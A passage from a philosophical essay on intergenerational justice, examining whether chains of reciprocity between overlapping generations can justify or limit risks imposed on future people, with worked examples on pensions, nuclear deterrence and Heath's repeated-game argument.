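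Gosseries therefore says that neither model is directly relevant to environmental questions. The same limit applies to other hazards that appear late. Pension schemes are good evidence that generations can exchange support while they overlap, and they may pool the risk of outliving one's savings. But they don't create a debt to the people who would face a hazard after the exchange has ended.

### When generations differ in size

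Suppose ten people inherit a stock of 100 and pass on all 100 to twenty people. They have satisfied the descending maxim, because the total hasn't fallen, but each person's share has dropped from 10 to 5. Gosseries observes that the standard version of indirect reciprocity does not adjust for changes in population, while egalitarian theories are more naturally framed in terms of what each person gets.

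A supporter of the descending model could require each generation to preserve the amount per head. The ten people would then owe 200, so they would have to create another 100. That extra duty is hard to ground in what they received, which was only 100. Perhaps they owe it because they chose to have so many children, or because the children have an equal claim to a decent share, but neither reason is reciprocity. If the population shrinks and only five people follow the ten, the per-head rule requires a stock of only 50, while the original maxim still requires 100.

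This arithmetic fits land and houses better than it fits knowledge. Twenty people can use a recipe for a vaccine as well as ten can, so a growing population does not reduce each person's share of it. How much worse off the twenty are therefore depends on what the stock consists of.

Changes in population affect pensions more directly. Suppose G1 has 10 members, G2 has 20 and G3 has 10. While G2 is working, each of its members pays 5, for a total of 100, which gives each member of G1 a pension of 10. When G2 retires, 10 workers have to support 20 pensioners, and there are several ways to share the burden.

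| Rule for G3 | Each of 10 workers pays | Each of 20 pensioners receives |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the same contribution per worker as G2 did | 5 | 2.5 |
| Repay the total that G2 paid | 10 | 5 |
| Keep the pension that each member of G1 had | 20 | 10 |

The ascending maxim requires at least the payments in the middle row. There, each member of G2 paid 5 and gets 5 back, but each member of G3 has to pay twice as much as G2's workers because there are fewer of them. In the top row, G2 becomes a last rider because its members get back only half of what they paid. In the bottom row, they get back double, and G3's workers will lose unless the next generation pays as generously. Even under the middle row, if G4 has only five members, each must pay 20 to return what G3 paid.

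Economic growth can hide the problem for a time. Sá Valente cites a result of the economist Paul Samuelson, that a pay-as-you-go scheme gives a real return equal to the growth of the labour force plus the growth of productivity. That sum is an approximation for small rates. Over a whole generation, if workers always pay the same share of their wages, the amount that pensioners get back for each unit they paid in is

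(1 + n) × (1 + g),

where n is the growth of the workforce and g is the growth of wages. In the top row of the table the workforce halves and wages stay flat, so the result is 0.5 × 1, and pensioners recover half their contributions. If wages had doubled in the meantime, it would be 0.5 × 2, and they would recover everything. Samuelson was writing in 1958, when the baby boom was well under way and productivity was growing fast. The same scheme looks much less generous once both slow down.

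The double model gives a different result because it ties pensions to what people spent on children. Suppose each child costs 10 to raise. The 10 members of G1 raise 20 children for a total of 200, so each member of G2 later repays 10 and each member of G1 receives 20. G2's 20 members raise only 10 children, for a total of 100. Each member of G3 also repays 10, but each member of G2 receives only 5. A worker pays the same amount whether she belongs to a large generation or a small one, and pensions rise and fall with the number of children.

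This protects small generations from paying more because of their size, but it can be hard on the old. Members of G2 get a quarter of the pension their parents had, even those who raised large families if the scheme divides the total equally. Cosandey would instead link each person's pension to the children she raised or supported. This answers the parents' complaint but could leave someone who did neither without a pension, even if she had wanted children and been unable to have them, or had been too poor to help with anyone else's. A minimum pension would protect her, but it would be justified by need rather than reciprocity.

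### Reciprocity over whole lives

Bognár (2024), in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Justice between Age Groups*, uses a simple model of indirect reciprocity to show how cooperation can break down when outside conditions, including the population, change. He concludes that principles of justice between age groups must take account of whether cooperation would remain stable. He applies this conclusion to the dispute between distributive egalitarians, who want people to have fair shares, and relational egalitarians, who care more about whether people can live together as equals.

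In the pension example, a rule that makes each of ten workers pay 20 may look fair to the twenty pensioners who were counting on the money, but it won't help them if the workers abandon the scheme. Stability therefore matters, but it isn't enough for justice. An arrangement that leaves its burdens to the unborn may be very stable for as long as they are unable to object.

According to Gentile and Sacconi, Gosseries responds to changing populations in a 2026 article by proposing to measure reciprocity between birth cohorts over whole lives instead of between age groups. The workers who support pensioners this year will later be pensioners themselves, so the apparent exchange between young and old is partly an exchange between the same people at different ages. In a single year, G2 might pay 5 per person and get no pension, but its lifetime accounts would show whether it later got back 2.5,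 5 or 10.

Comparing cohorts over their whole lives is the right comparison if the complaint is that one cohort does worse than another, but the information is harder to get. Sá Valente and Gosseries point out that researchers can compare age groups using data from a single point in time, while comparing cohorts requires following people for life and making forecasts about the young. They also deny that every cohort should get back exactly what it paid. If younger people will live longer and in better conditions, it may be fair for them to contribute more to healthcare than they receive. Lifetime figures can show a net transfer between cohorts, but judging whether it is unjust also requires knowing how well off the cohorts are.

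Elisabetta Galeotti, in the same collection, is more sceptical. Gentile and Sacconi report that she thinks unstable populations make this kind of comparative reciprocity unworkable, and that she would instead guarantee people enough at each stage of life. She favours more generous support for the young, because deprivation in childhood can leave lasting disadvantages. Her principle removes the need to calculate what each cohort has paid in, and it protects people who contributed little. But it does not solve the problem of numbers, because ten workers would still have to provide enough for twenty pensioners.

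## Turning duties about benefits into limits on risk

Under the descending, ascending and double models, some people owe benefits to others, but none of the models implies that anyone may endanger anyone else. Defending a risky policy by appeal to the chain therefore requires a further premise. The descending model is the best place to look for one, because under the other two, people whose lives will never overlap with ours have no claim.

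### The permission argument

1. Earlier generations exposed us to danger without asking us.
2. We gained from the activities that created the danger.
3. We will pass these gains on to the next generation.
4. So we may expose the next generation to danger in our turn.

The conclusion does not follow, even if all the premises are true. They establish that A endangered and benefited B and that B will benefit C, but not that C should have to put up with a danger from B. Ann can't complain about Ben's driving because she endangers him in the same way, but C has done nothing to B. If A wrongly endangered B, then B has a complaint against A and perhaps a claim to compensation, which B cannot collect from C by endangering C.

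It is already hard to explain why a benefit from A should oblige B to benefit C, even though C loses nothing by it. Passing a grievance down the chain is harder to justify, because B then burdens C for a wrong A did, and C never agreed to bear that burden.

A defender could reply that the benefits and dangers come together. Earlier people could not have left us railways without railway accidents, and an heir who takes a house also takes its leaking roof. This reply is plausible where nobody could have separated the two, but it does not cover a danger that the giver could easily have removed. If I give a child a bicycle with bad brakes that I could have replaced for very little money, the bicycle's value does not justify the danger. People born into a dangerous world also cannot refuse it, as an heir can refuse a house.

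Another reply is that C will one day expose D, so every generation both endangers others and faces danger, much as drivers do. Older pupils at a boarding school sometimes defend hazing this way, by saying that they went through it, that belonging to the school was worth it, and that the new pupils will have their turn. Few people accept this defence, though it sounds a little better if the new pupils knew of the custom and chose the school anyway. The reply also fails at the end of the chain. If civilisation collapses, the generation that suffers the collapse gets no turn to expose others and loses the gains that were supposed to make its own exposure fair.

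A more modest strategy is to say that B owes C a certain inheritance, and that any risk which leaves C with that inheritance does C no wrong. B may then impose any risk that the duty does not forbid. This assumes that C has no separate claim to safety. Anyone who starts, as Hansson does, from a right not to face risks from others will reject that assumption. Even if C has no such claim, we still need to know what the duty implies when the inheritance might be lost.

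### Two ways to add risk to the descending maxim

Gosseries states the maxim but does not say how to value capital that may be lost. The maxim can be extended to cover this in at least two ways, both of which are reconstructions rather than his own view.

- Hazard test: a generation must hand on no greater chance of serious loss than it inherited.
- Expected-stock test: the stock it hands on, multiplied by the chance that the stock survives, must be at least as large as the same product for the stock it inherited.

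Suppose a generation inherits a stock S with a hazard h, the chance of losing everything, and passes on a stock S′ with a hazard h′. The hazard test requires h′ ≤ h, and the expected-stock test requires (1 − h′)S′ ≥ (1 − h)S. If the generation inherits 100 with a 2 percent hazard, its expected stock is 98. The table shows four things it might do.

| Stock handed on | Chance of losing all of it | Expected stock | Hazard test | Expected-stock test |
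|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 98 | Passes | Passes |
| 150 | 20% | 120 | Fails | Passes |
| 90 | 1% | 89.1 | Passes | Fails |
| 105 | 10% | 94.5 | Fails | Fails |

A supporter of risky growth has in mind the generation that hands on 150. That generation leaves its successors better off on average, but it also makes their ruin ten times as likely. The generation that hands on 90 shows that the hazard test isn't enough by itself. The test has to supplement the original maxim, which already forbids running the stock down to 90.

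The expected-stock test allows any hazard if the possible gain is large enough. At a hazard of 50 percent, the generation must hand on 196 to pass. At 99 percent, it passes by handing on 9,800 if the gamble succeeds, even though its successors would almost certainly get nothing. Repeating the gamble makes this worse. If ten generations in a row multiply the stock by 1.5 and each accepts a 20 percent chance of losing it, the expected stock rises from 100 to about 619. But there is an 89 percent chance that nothing is left, and only an 11 percent chance that the stock reaches about 5,770.

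The average would be a sensible guide if the stock had many parts that failed independently. With a hundred dams, each worth 1.5 and each with a 20 percent chance of bursting, about eighty would survive, leaving the next generation with close to 120. But if one event would destroy all the dams together, the next generation would have either 150 or nothing. In *Environmental Risks and Future Generations*, Howarth (1992) makes the related criticism that cost-benefit analysis has a limited ability to handle fairness between generations and uncertainty in cases such as radioactive waste and climate change.

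Who owns the stock also matters. Gosseries quotes the saying that we borrow the Earth from our children, and on Bourgeois's view the inheritance belongs to every generation in common. Suppose a trustee holds 100 for a child and stakes all of it on a bet with an 80 percent chance of returning 150. If she loses, she can't excuse herself by saying the expected return was 120. This example supports something like the hazard test. But we expect trustees to invest, and every investment carries some risk, so trusteeship doesn't support a ban on all new danger.

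The hazard test amounts to such a ban unless the generation removes an equal danger somewhere else. Suppose new medicines would triple the stock but raise the hazard from 2 percent to 2.1 percent. The test forbids them, but most people would probably want their parents to have gone ahead. To allow the medicines while forbidding the 20 percent gamble, we would need a rule for how much added danger a given gain in wealth can justify, and the idea of returning what one received does not provide one.

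The political scientist Joseph Nye proposes a standard close to the hazard test in ASPI Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). He writes that we owe future generations "equal chances of survival", but that this does not require the complete absence of risk. The standard of equal chances becomes ambiguous when the same risk recurs.

### The same small risk, many times

Suppose each of twenty generations accepts a 5 percent chance of a collapse that ends the chain. The chance that the chain survives all twenty is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent. The chance of survival falls below half at the fourteenth generation. If each generation accepted a 2 percent chance of collapse instead, the chain would have about a 67 percent chance of surviving all twenty.

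Each generation after the first passes the hazard test because it has handed on exactly the hazard it inherited. Each may also have kept the stock intact and so pass the expected-stock test. Both tests are applied to one generation at a time, so every generation after the first can pass them even though the whole chain will probably fail.

Whether this wrongs anyone depends on whether people survive a collapse. If nobody survives, everyone who ever lives faces the same 5 percent risk in her own time, so in a sense the generations have equal chances. People who never come to exist cannot have had less than others. If there are survivors and they go on having children, the chances are very unequal, because the first generation has a 5 percent chance of living during or after a collapse and the twentieth has a 64 percent chance.

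Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, makes this point about nuclear war. A major war would harm the generation it struck, which he calls generation H, and every generation born after H. If only H stood to suffer, one might defend the risk by saying that every generation makes the same bargain and H was unlucky. That defence does not cover the later generations, who would inherit the damage without having had the benefits of the bargain. Rendall relies on research from the 1990s indicating that some people would survive even a catastrophic war.

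A defender of the hazard test could respond by counting a later generation's total chance of living after a collapse, including collapses before its birth. That version would require the hazard to shrink over time, because under a constant hazard, however small, the chance that the chain survives keeps falling towards zero. If the hazard started at 5 percent and fell by a fifth with each generation, the chain would have about a 78 percent chance of never collapsing.

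### Applying the mountain-hut rules to danger

The signs in Gosseries's mountain hut can also serve as rules about danger. Under the three versions in his 2008 article, hikers must leave the hut "clean", or as clean as they found it, or as clean as they would have liked to find it. In the table's illustrative figures, "clean" means a hazard of at most 3 percent, and the hikers would have liked to find a hazard of 1 percent.

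| Rule | Largest hazard one may leave after inheriting 2% | Largest hazard one may leave after inheriting 20% |
|---|---|---|
| As clean as you found it | 2% | 20% |
| As clean as you would have liked to find it | 1% | 1% |
| Clean | 3% | 3% |

A generation that inherits a 2 percent risk and leaves a 2.5 percent risk has broken the rule about leaving the hut as it was, but it has still left the hut clean. A generation that inherits 2 percent and leaves 20 percent has broken all three rules. If it had inherited 20 percent, it would have complied with the rule about leaving the hut as it was, although its successors would face the same danger. Under that rule, one reckless generation therefore makes recklessness permissible for everyone after it, just as one default lowers the stock that later generations owe.

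The rule about what one would have liked is more useful when applied to the combination of wealth and danger we would have wanted earlier people to leave us. Applied to danger alone, it would set the limit at zero, because nobody would like to find any danger. A generation for which 100 means comfort would probably prefer 100 with a 2 percent hazard to 150 with a 20 percent hazard. If 100 meant hunger and 150 meant enough to eat, it might reasonably prefer the gamble. Rendall uses a test of this kind, adapted from Rawls. He argues that people who did not know which century they would live in would refuse to rely on thousands of nuclear weapons, because the benefits might last a century or two, while survivors of a war would live with the consequences for thousands of years.

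His test accounts for repeated risks, unlike the rule about leaving the hut as one found it. But only that weaker rule comes from reciprocity in the ordinary sense of returning what one received. A fixed standard of cleanliness would bind even hikers who had found the hut filthy or had built it themselves. So the rules that better protect future people depend less on chain reciprocity.

None of the signs covers a danger that ends before the next hikers arrive. A hiker who leaves the gas tap open all night and closes it in the morning leaves the hut as clean as she found it and passes on no hazard. But she risked destroying the hut before the next hikers could use it, and they may never find out. To cover this case, the hazard test has to count the risks a generation takes during its own time with things its successors will need, as well as the dangers it leaves behind.

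### Pensions that share risk between cohorts

Some institutions spread risk across people of different ages. The philosopher Michael Otsuka defends one of them, the collective pension, in *How to Pool Risks across Generations* (2023). He starts with a worker who saves alone. She may outlive her savings, and to protect herself she can buy an annuity, which pays a fixed income for life. Before buying it, she has to move her money from shares into bonds in case the market falls just before she retires, so she gives up some of the higher returns expected from shares.

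Workers of the same age can do better by forming a tontine, in which the savings of those who die early go to those who live longer. They then don't need annuities and can stay in shares until they retire. If the scheme also keeps admitting young workers, the new contributions help to pay pensions. The fund then rarely has to sell shares when prices are low, so it can stay in shares permanently.

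Otsuka's cohorts also make agreements with one another. Suppose two cohorts each expect their investments to yield 100. One retires after a crash with 70, and the other retires after a boom with 130. Under an agreement to even out such differences, the lucky cohort gives 30 to the other, and both have 100. Otsuka thinks it is rational to accept these terms at the start of working life, when people know little about how long they will live or how the stock market will be doing when they retire. Workers could refuse to join at that point, but anyone who joined and later left would face a heavy penalty.

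This is much closer to the mutual permission between drivers than the chain of generations is, because each cohort could turn out to be the one that gains, people accept the danger for themselves, and somebody is available to make up the loss.

Heath (2025), in *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, objects that a pension combines three systems, and that the one linking generations does not pool risk. In that one, the retirement system, workers give up consumption now in return for goods that younger people will produce later. Heath says that indirect reciprocity sustains this cooperation between generations. The second system, the tontine, pools the risk of a long life, but only among people of about the same age. This risk is large, since average life expectancy at 65 is about 19 more years in most developed countries, with a standard deviation of seven years. The third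 system evens out the difference between retiring in a good market and retiring in a bad one. Heath thinks it is unlikely to spread costs and benefits over more than about ten years, and he counts it as cooperation within a generation too.

In his reply, Otsuka agrees that earning compound returns on savings does not pool risk between generations. But he maintains that even if the smoothing covers less than a generation, people still need an institution that outlives them, because otherwise they couldn't safely keep so much of their money in shares. He seems right about why the institution must last, but this does not show that people in the distant future share the losses, which is what matters for the permission argument.

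Experience in the Netherlands, which had large collective schemes of this type, supports Heath's view of how far the sharing extends. Van Ewijk (2025), in *Voluntary collective pensions*, cites an estimate that current members bore 96 percent of the risk and future participants 4 percent after regulators limited the period over which funds could spread a shock. In theory, spreading shocks over an infinite horizon could raise welfare by as much as 20 percent. Van Ewijk denies that this kind of sharing could rest on reciprocity, even delayed reciprocity, because the other parties are not yet born or are too young to take part.

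Badly designed pensions can also shift risk instead of sharing it. Bohn (2005), in *Who Bears What Risk?*, points out that a fixed promise to retirees leaves younger cohorts and future generations with more than their proportional share of the risk. If the economy does badly, retirees still collect the full amount and others must make up the difference. Such a scheme may link several generations without giving the later ones a chance to agree to the terms. Whether the risk is fair therefore depends on who can gain under the terms and who can refuse them, not just on whether the generations share an institution.

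### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence also distributes benefits and dangers over several generations, but nobody could compensate the losers as a lucky cohort compensates an unlucky one. Rendall grants, for the sake of argument, that nuclear weapons make major war very unlikely. Until deterrence fails, each generation in a nuclear state is then less likely to die in a war. The generations before the war get the benefits, and those after it suffer the harm. In a later article, Rendall adds that those who possess the weapons now get most of the benefits. According to the permission argument, we pass on our gains along with the danger, but a nuclear war would destroy much of what we meant to pass on.

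How likely that is depends on how yearly risks add up. Rendall says an estimate of 1 percent a year for the Cold War is not outlandish, and at that rate the chance of war exceeds 50 percent after 69 years. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, objects that such calculations treat each year as a separate coin flip. War was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened leaders in 1962. He also warns that, on the coin-flip model, a 1 percent chance every forty years becomes 99 percent after eight thousand years. The correct figure is about 87 percent, but this hardly affects his point.

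Nye's objection shows that we can't predict the date of a war by multiplying probabilities. It is less effective against the claim that war will eventually come. That claim holds even if the years are not independent, as long as the danger in each year, given everything that has happened before, never falls below some minimum above zero. War is avoidable in the long run only if the danger keeps falling. Nye cites a calculation by the weapons designer Richard Garwin in which the risk starts at 1 percent and drops by a fifth every year, so that the total for all time is only about 5 percent. Rendall replies that this rate is optimistic, and that people who think rivalry between states is permanent have no reason to expect a steady decline.

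*False Twins* (Stärk, 2025) compares nuclear deterrence with inaction on climate change and finds that they endanger future people on different timelines. Climate risks accumulate and intensify from one generation to the next. Nuclear risks are "transient", in that the danger from past choices is over if no catastrophe occurred. A nuclear war may be no more likely in 2080 than in 2030, but the chance of one happening at some point grows the longer states keep the weapons.

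If each generation runs a fresh 5 percent risk that does not carry over, the chance that all ten generations survive is about 60 percent. If each instead adds 5 percentage points to a permanent risk, the tenth faces a 50 percent hazard, and the chance that all ten survive is about 3 percent. Every generation in the second case fails the hazard test because it leaves more danger than it found. No generation in the first case adds to the danger it inherited, which fits Stärk's remark that the nuclear threat appears manageable at each point in time.

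The timelines also affect how much a generation can reduce the risk it passes on. Carbon already in the atmosphere goes on warming the planet after emissions stop, whereas a state that dismantles its weapons and doesn't rebuild them passes on much less of a nuclear hazard. This makes it harder for a generation to excuse keeping the weapons on the grounds that it inherited them. Stärk argues that it isn't enough for each generation to guard the weapons carefully and hand responsibility to the next without a sustained commitment to disarmament. She also expects the perceived benefits of deterrence to last, but thinks the appeal of fossil fuels will fade.

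Even a state that did disarm would resemble the hiker with the gas tap. If it kept its weapons for eighty years, avoided war and then dismantled them, its successors would inherit an intact world, but it would have put their inheritance at risk throughout that time. We would overlook that risk if we counted only what they received.

Nye replies that safety is not the only thing worth handing down. People who have benefited from liberty may want their descendants to have it too, and deterrence may protect it. Rendall responds by asking whether the Crusaders would have had the right to risk a nuclear holocaust to keep Jerusalem if nuclear weapons had existed in the twelfth century. We would not want earlier people to have endangered the planet for their ideals, and later people may feel the same about ours. The comparison is a little unfair to Nye, since liberty lets later people choose their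 own ideals and a crusade did not. But it shows that we can't assume our successors would accept a danger merely because it protects what we value most.

Rendall recommends that Russia and the United States cut their arsenals to around 200 warheads each rather than disarm completely. He fears that nuclear states that disarmed completely would race to rearm in a crisis, which could make war more likely than it is now. He argues that people who believe major war can't be abolished should support deep cuts even if smaller arsenals deter less reliably. He thinks an earlier war with limited damage is better than a later one with unlimited damage, partly because the people who benefit from the weapons would then bear more of the harm.

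A hazard test based only on the probability of serious loss would forbid that policy. Suppose cutting the arsenals raised the chance of war from 1 percent to 4 percent but reduced the damage from 100 to 10. The expected loss would fall from 1 to 0.4, and something would survive even the worst outcome. The expected-stock test correctly permits the policy because it measures how much would be left. Although that test is too permissive about gambling everything for a larger prize, a rule about danger still has to include this measure.

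## Checking whether self-interest would hold the chain together

Even if a generation owes its successors an intact stock and a limited hazard, someone born in 2200 can't force it to meet that obligation. Some philosophers hope she won't need to, because each generation depends on the next in old age and would damage its own prospects by cheating people further down the chain. If they are right, the non-reciprocity problem is much less serious, because we have a self-interested reason to treat remote people fairly.

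### Gauthier's thread of overlapping lives

The philosopher David Gauthier treats morality as a bargain for mutual advantage. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he pointed out that generations overlap. Everyone deals with people both older and younger than herself, which makes her part of "a continuous thread of interaction" that runs from the remote past to the far future. When she settles terms with older people, she has to remember that she will need similar terms from younger people, who will need them from people younger still.

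Gustaf Arrhenius gives an example in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*. You want your daughter to look after you in old age, because paying for care would cost you more than £10,000. She will one day need care from a nephew of yours who is not yet born, and you both know that he will provide it only if he has £10,000 in the bank. If you don't set that money aside for him, your daughter will save for her own old age instead of spending her time and money on you. It is therefore in your interest to provide for the nephew. He can in a sense punish you, even if your lives never overlap.

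The threat affects you only because the nephew would refuse to help without the money. If he would help your daughter anyway, you could spend the £10,000 on yourself. Gauthier therefore needs a reason to think that later people would refuse to cooperate if they were treated badly, and Joseph Heath tried to give one.

### Heath's repeated game

In *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (1997), Heath answered Kevin Sauvé, who had argued that Gauthier's solution to the prisoner's dilemma fails between generations. Sauvé reasoned that if each generation saves only on condition that earlier ones did, none will ever save. Heath replied with a repeated game. According to a family of results known as the folk theorem, self-interested players can sustain cooperation if their dealings have no fixed end, because anyone who cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation later. Heath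 relies on a standard variant in which the players are overlapping generations. As Reglitz explains, Heath's 2013 restatement presents this as indirect reciprocity, where it is enough that your cooperation now leads somebody to cooperate later.

Arrhenius uses a simpler version of the game. People live for eighty years and one person is born every twenty years, so four people of different ages are alive in each twenty-year period. In every period, each of them either cooperates or defects, for example in growing corn. If x people cooperate, each cooperator gets 2x and each defector gets 2x + 3.

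| Number who cooperate | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | – |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 3 |

A person who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 1, whatever the others do, and reduces each of the others' payoffs by 2. In a single period, four selfish people would all defect and get 3 each, although each would get 8 if they all cooperated.

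Repetition changes this for everyone except the oldest person, who will be gone before anyone can punish her. Under Heath's "trigger strategy", people cooperate in every period except their last, until somebody who is not in her last period defects. After that, everyone defects forever. If everyone follows the strategy, the three younger people in each period cooperate and get 6 each, while the oldest defects and gets 9. Each person's lifetime total is then 6 + 6 + 6 + 9 = 27. Someone who defects in her first period gets 7 in that period but only 3 in each of the other three, for a total of 16.

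The person with one period left after the current one gains the least from cooperating, but she still does better than if she defects. Cooperating gives her 6 now and 9 later, for a total of 15, while defecting gives her 7 now and 3 later, for a total of 10.

### The fertiliser

Suppose the four people alive in period 1 can use a fertiliser that raises the reward for cooperating from 2x to 3x in that period only. The soil then yields as usual until period 5, when it becomes permanently useless. Each of the four gains 3, and all of them die before the soil fails.

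Heath argues that using the fertiliser would hurt them anyway. He uses backward induction, which means working out the last step first and reasoning back from it.

1. In period 5 nobody has anything to gain from cooperating, so nobody does.
2. In period 4 people know that cooperation will end in period 5 whatever they do. They lose nothing later by defecting now, so they all defect.
3. In period 3 people foresee this and defect too.
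4. The same reasoning applies in period 2 and then in period 1.

Everyone, including the people who used the fertiliser, therefore gets 3 in every period. Someone born in period 1 gets 12 over her life instead of 27, so she has a selfish reason not to use the fertiliser. Heath concludes that every generation has "an effective threat" against all earlier ones, since it can end their cooperation by refusing to cooperate itself.

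As Heath notes in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice*, the argument excludes depletionary policies by combining the self-interest of living people with the assumption that later people will be rational. It involves no claim that we have a duty to posterity. This approach lets him avoid the nonidentity problem, but it also means that the ruin of later people counts against a policy only if that ruin would hurt the people who adopt it.

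Heath thinks this kind of unravelling does occur. He mentions baby boomers who wanted to leave the Canada Pension Plan in the 1990s. He argues that they had contributed so little that they expected younger people to refuse to fund their pensions, which gave them a reason to leave first. But the people who would pay and the people who would collect overlapped for decades, so this example doesn't show that workers would abandon a pension scheme today on learning that farmland will fail after their grandchildren have died.

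### Would people reason backwards?

Arrhenius is reluctant to rest a theory of justice on backward induction. It requires people to be extremely rational and to believe the same of one another, and it sometimes leads to absurd conclusions. For example, a professor tells her students that she will give an exam one day next week, and that they will have no good reason that morning to expect it. The students work out that it can't be on Friday, because by Friday morning they would be expecting it. With Friday excluded, it can't be on Thursday either, and so on back to Monday. They wrongly conclude that there will be no exam.

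Heath could reply that his argument needs only a few steps, each of which concerns an ordinary incentive rather than a puzzle about expectations. Farmers who know that next year's harvest will fail regardless have less reason to keep on good terms with their neighbours. But the induction requires people to know roughly when cooperation will end. *Indirect Reciprocity, Golden Opportunities for Defection, and Inclusive Reputation* (2013) finds a similar limit in evolutionary models of reputation-based reciprocity. In those models, an evolutionary form of backward induction can destroy cooperation, but only through strategies that count and then stop cooperating. People who have read that the soil will fail in period 5 can follow such a strategy, but people who face a vague danger at some point in the next few centuries cannot.

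Doubts about the induction are worse for Heath than they may first appear. If people don't reason backwards, they will go on cooperating until the soil fails, and the users of the fertiliser will get both their extra harvest and a comfortable old age. Self-interest therefore protects posterity only if living people would stop helping one another because of a distant disaster.

### Ruin that ends, and cooperation that barely pays

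Even if the induction is sound, it applies only when the ruin is permanent. In Arrhenius's first counterexample, the soil fails in period 5 and recovers in period 6. People who will still be alive in period 6 have a reason to keep cooperation going through the bad years. Arrhenius describes a strategy that excuses people for defecting in their last period, in the last period when they can gain from cooperation, and in any period when there is nothing to gain.

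In period 4, the two older people defect and get 7 each, while the two younger ones cooperate and get 4 each. Nobody cooperates in period 5, and in period 6 everything returns to normal. The person born in period 4 gets 4 + 3 + 6 + 9 = 22 over her life. If she defected in period 4, cooperation would never resume, and she would get 5 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 14. So she cooperates, and the people of period 1 lose nothing by using the fertiliser. The people of period 6 can then use it again, and their successors can repeat the policy forever.

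The ruin may last for two periods fewer than the number of generations alive at once. With four generations alive at once, the limit is two periods of twenty years, or forty years. Heath's own model has eight, so its limit is six periods. If we divided the same eighty-year life into eight generations of ten years, the limit would rise from forty years to sixty, although nothing about the people or the soil had changed. Arrhenius asks how one could divide people into generations without being arbitrary, and says that Heath does not discuss this.

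In the second counterexample, the damage is permanent but incomplete. From period 5 onwards, cooperation yields only a tiny amount more than the 3 that people get without it. That is still enough to keep them cooperating, so earlier people have no future breakdown to reason back from. The people of period 1 can therefore take almost everything that cooperation would have given their successors.

Arrhenius also notices that a policy can worsen what people get without cooperation, for instance by leaving fewer fish in the river and less game in the forest. Suppose the fertiliser reduces what they get without cooperation from 3 to 0 and leaves cooperation worth 1. Later people must then cooperate to survive, and it would be strange if they refused. By Heath's definition, a policy is depletionary only if it makes cooperation worth less than going without it, so this policy isn't depletionary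 even though it leaves people destitute.

Heath admits that backward induction doesn't rule out inefficient outcomes. The game has many equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing only her own conduct. He chooses among them by imagining a bargain in which earlier and later generations share the gains roughly equally. Since game theory doesn't determine which threats are reasonable, he says, the theorist is free "quite literally, to make something up". He also borrows a distinction from Gauthier between people who would reject only depletionary policies and people who would reject every unfair one. Later people of the second kind would refuse to cooperate for a tiny share of the gains, so their predecessors would have to offer more.

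Arrhenius replies that such a refusal would be irrational, because later people would get even less by defecting. He adds that if an imaginary fair bargain decides what each generation gets, we could appeal to it directly and leave out the game. The second point seems decisive against the claim that self-interest alone protects later people, because selfish people have no reason to follow the bargain whenever an unfair equilibrium suits them better, though the bargain may well be a good account of justice. Stephen Gardiner is also unconvinced by Gauthier's and Rawls's attempts to connect generations in a chain. In *A Contract on Future Generations?* he argues that contract theory needs either rethinking or a new version specifically for relations between generations.

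### Gambling with the soil

In all these cases people know that the damage will happen. The following calculation, which is not in Arrhenius's article, extends his example to a gamble. Suppose the fertiliser has a probability p of permanently ruining the soil in period 5, and nobody finds out whether it will until then.

The person with one period left in period 4 has the least reason to cooperate. If she does, she gets 6 now, followed by 9 if the soil survives and 3 if it fails. If she defects, she gets 7 now and 3 later in either case. She therefore cooperates as long as

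6 + 9(1 − p) + 3p ≥ 7 + 3,

which simplifies to 6(1 − p) ≥ 1, or p ≤ 5/6. Defecting gains her 1 for certain but costs her the chance of an extra 6 in the next period, and that chance is worth more than 1 until ruin becomes very likely. The two younger people have more years at stake and would still cooperate at 8/9 and 11/12.

So the chain holds even with an 80 percent chance of permanent ruin. The table shows what a life is worth to people born at different times, assuming everyone cooperates until period 5, as the trigger strategy requires.

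| Born in | Without fertiliser | Fertiliser, soil survives | Fertiliser, soil fails | Average at 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Period 2 | 27 | 27 | 21 | 22.2 |
| Period 3 | 27 | 27 | 18 | 19.8 |
| Period 4 | 27 | 27 | 15 | 17.4 |
| Period 5 or later | 27 | 27 | 12 | 15 |

The person born in period 1 gains 3 from the gamble and bears none of the risk. Everyone born from period 5 onwards loses 12 on average. None of them can deter her, because the people who link her to them still find it worthwhile to support her.

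The figure of 5/6 depends on the payoffs Arrhenius chose. If defecting were more rewarding, so that a defector got 2x + 5 and everyone got 5 when nobody cooperated, the limit would fall to 1/2, but the pattern would be the same. The people in the middle care about their own next few decades, and they stop cooperating only when the danger to those decades is large compared with what they could gain by defecting, however many people would suffer afterwards.

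A danger that recurs every period has much the same effect. If the soil had a 75 percent chance of failing for good at the start of each period, everyone except the oldest would still do better by cooperating while it lasted. After five periods, the chance that it was still fertile would be about one in a thousand. Heath observes that his results need not change if humanity may come to an end, provided nobody knows when. He needs this point, because otherwise the certainty of an eventual last generation would make cooperation unravel from the start. But the same uncertainty also removes the threat against people who gamble, who can still expect support in old age because nobody knows which generation will be the last.

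Heath's threat regains some force if people learn the outcome early. Suppose they learn at the start of period 2 whether the soil is doomed. If it is, cooperation collapses at once, and the person born in period 1 gets 9 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 18. If it isn't, she gets 30. The safe option gives her 27, so the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of ruin is at most 1/4. Self-interest would therefore still allow a 20 percent chance of ruining everyone who comes later, but it is a better safeguard against dangers that are soon discovered than against those that stay hidden until the people who created them have died.

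### Who is still there to punish

The older generation can also make threats. Suppose a grandmother sees her daughter spending so freely that the granddaughter will inherit nothing. She can threaten to change her will unless her daughter saves some of the money for the child, which gives the daughter a selfish reason to save. But the grandmother loses this power when she hands over the money or dies, and the daughter can then spend everything. Most of what one generation leaves to the next, such as a stable climate, never gives the older generation this power, because no one can withhold it by changing a will.

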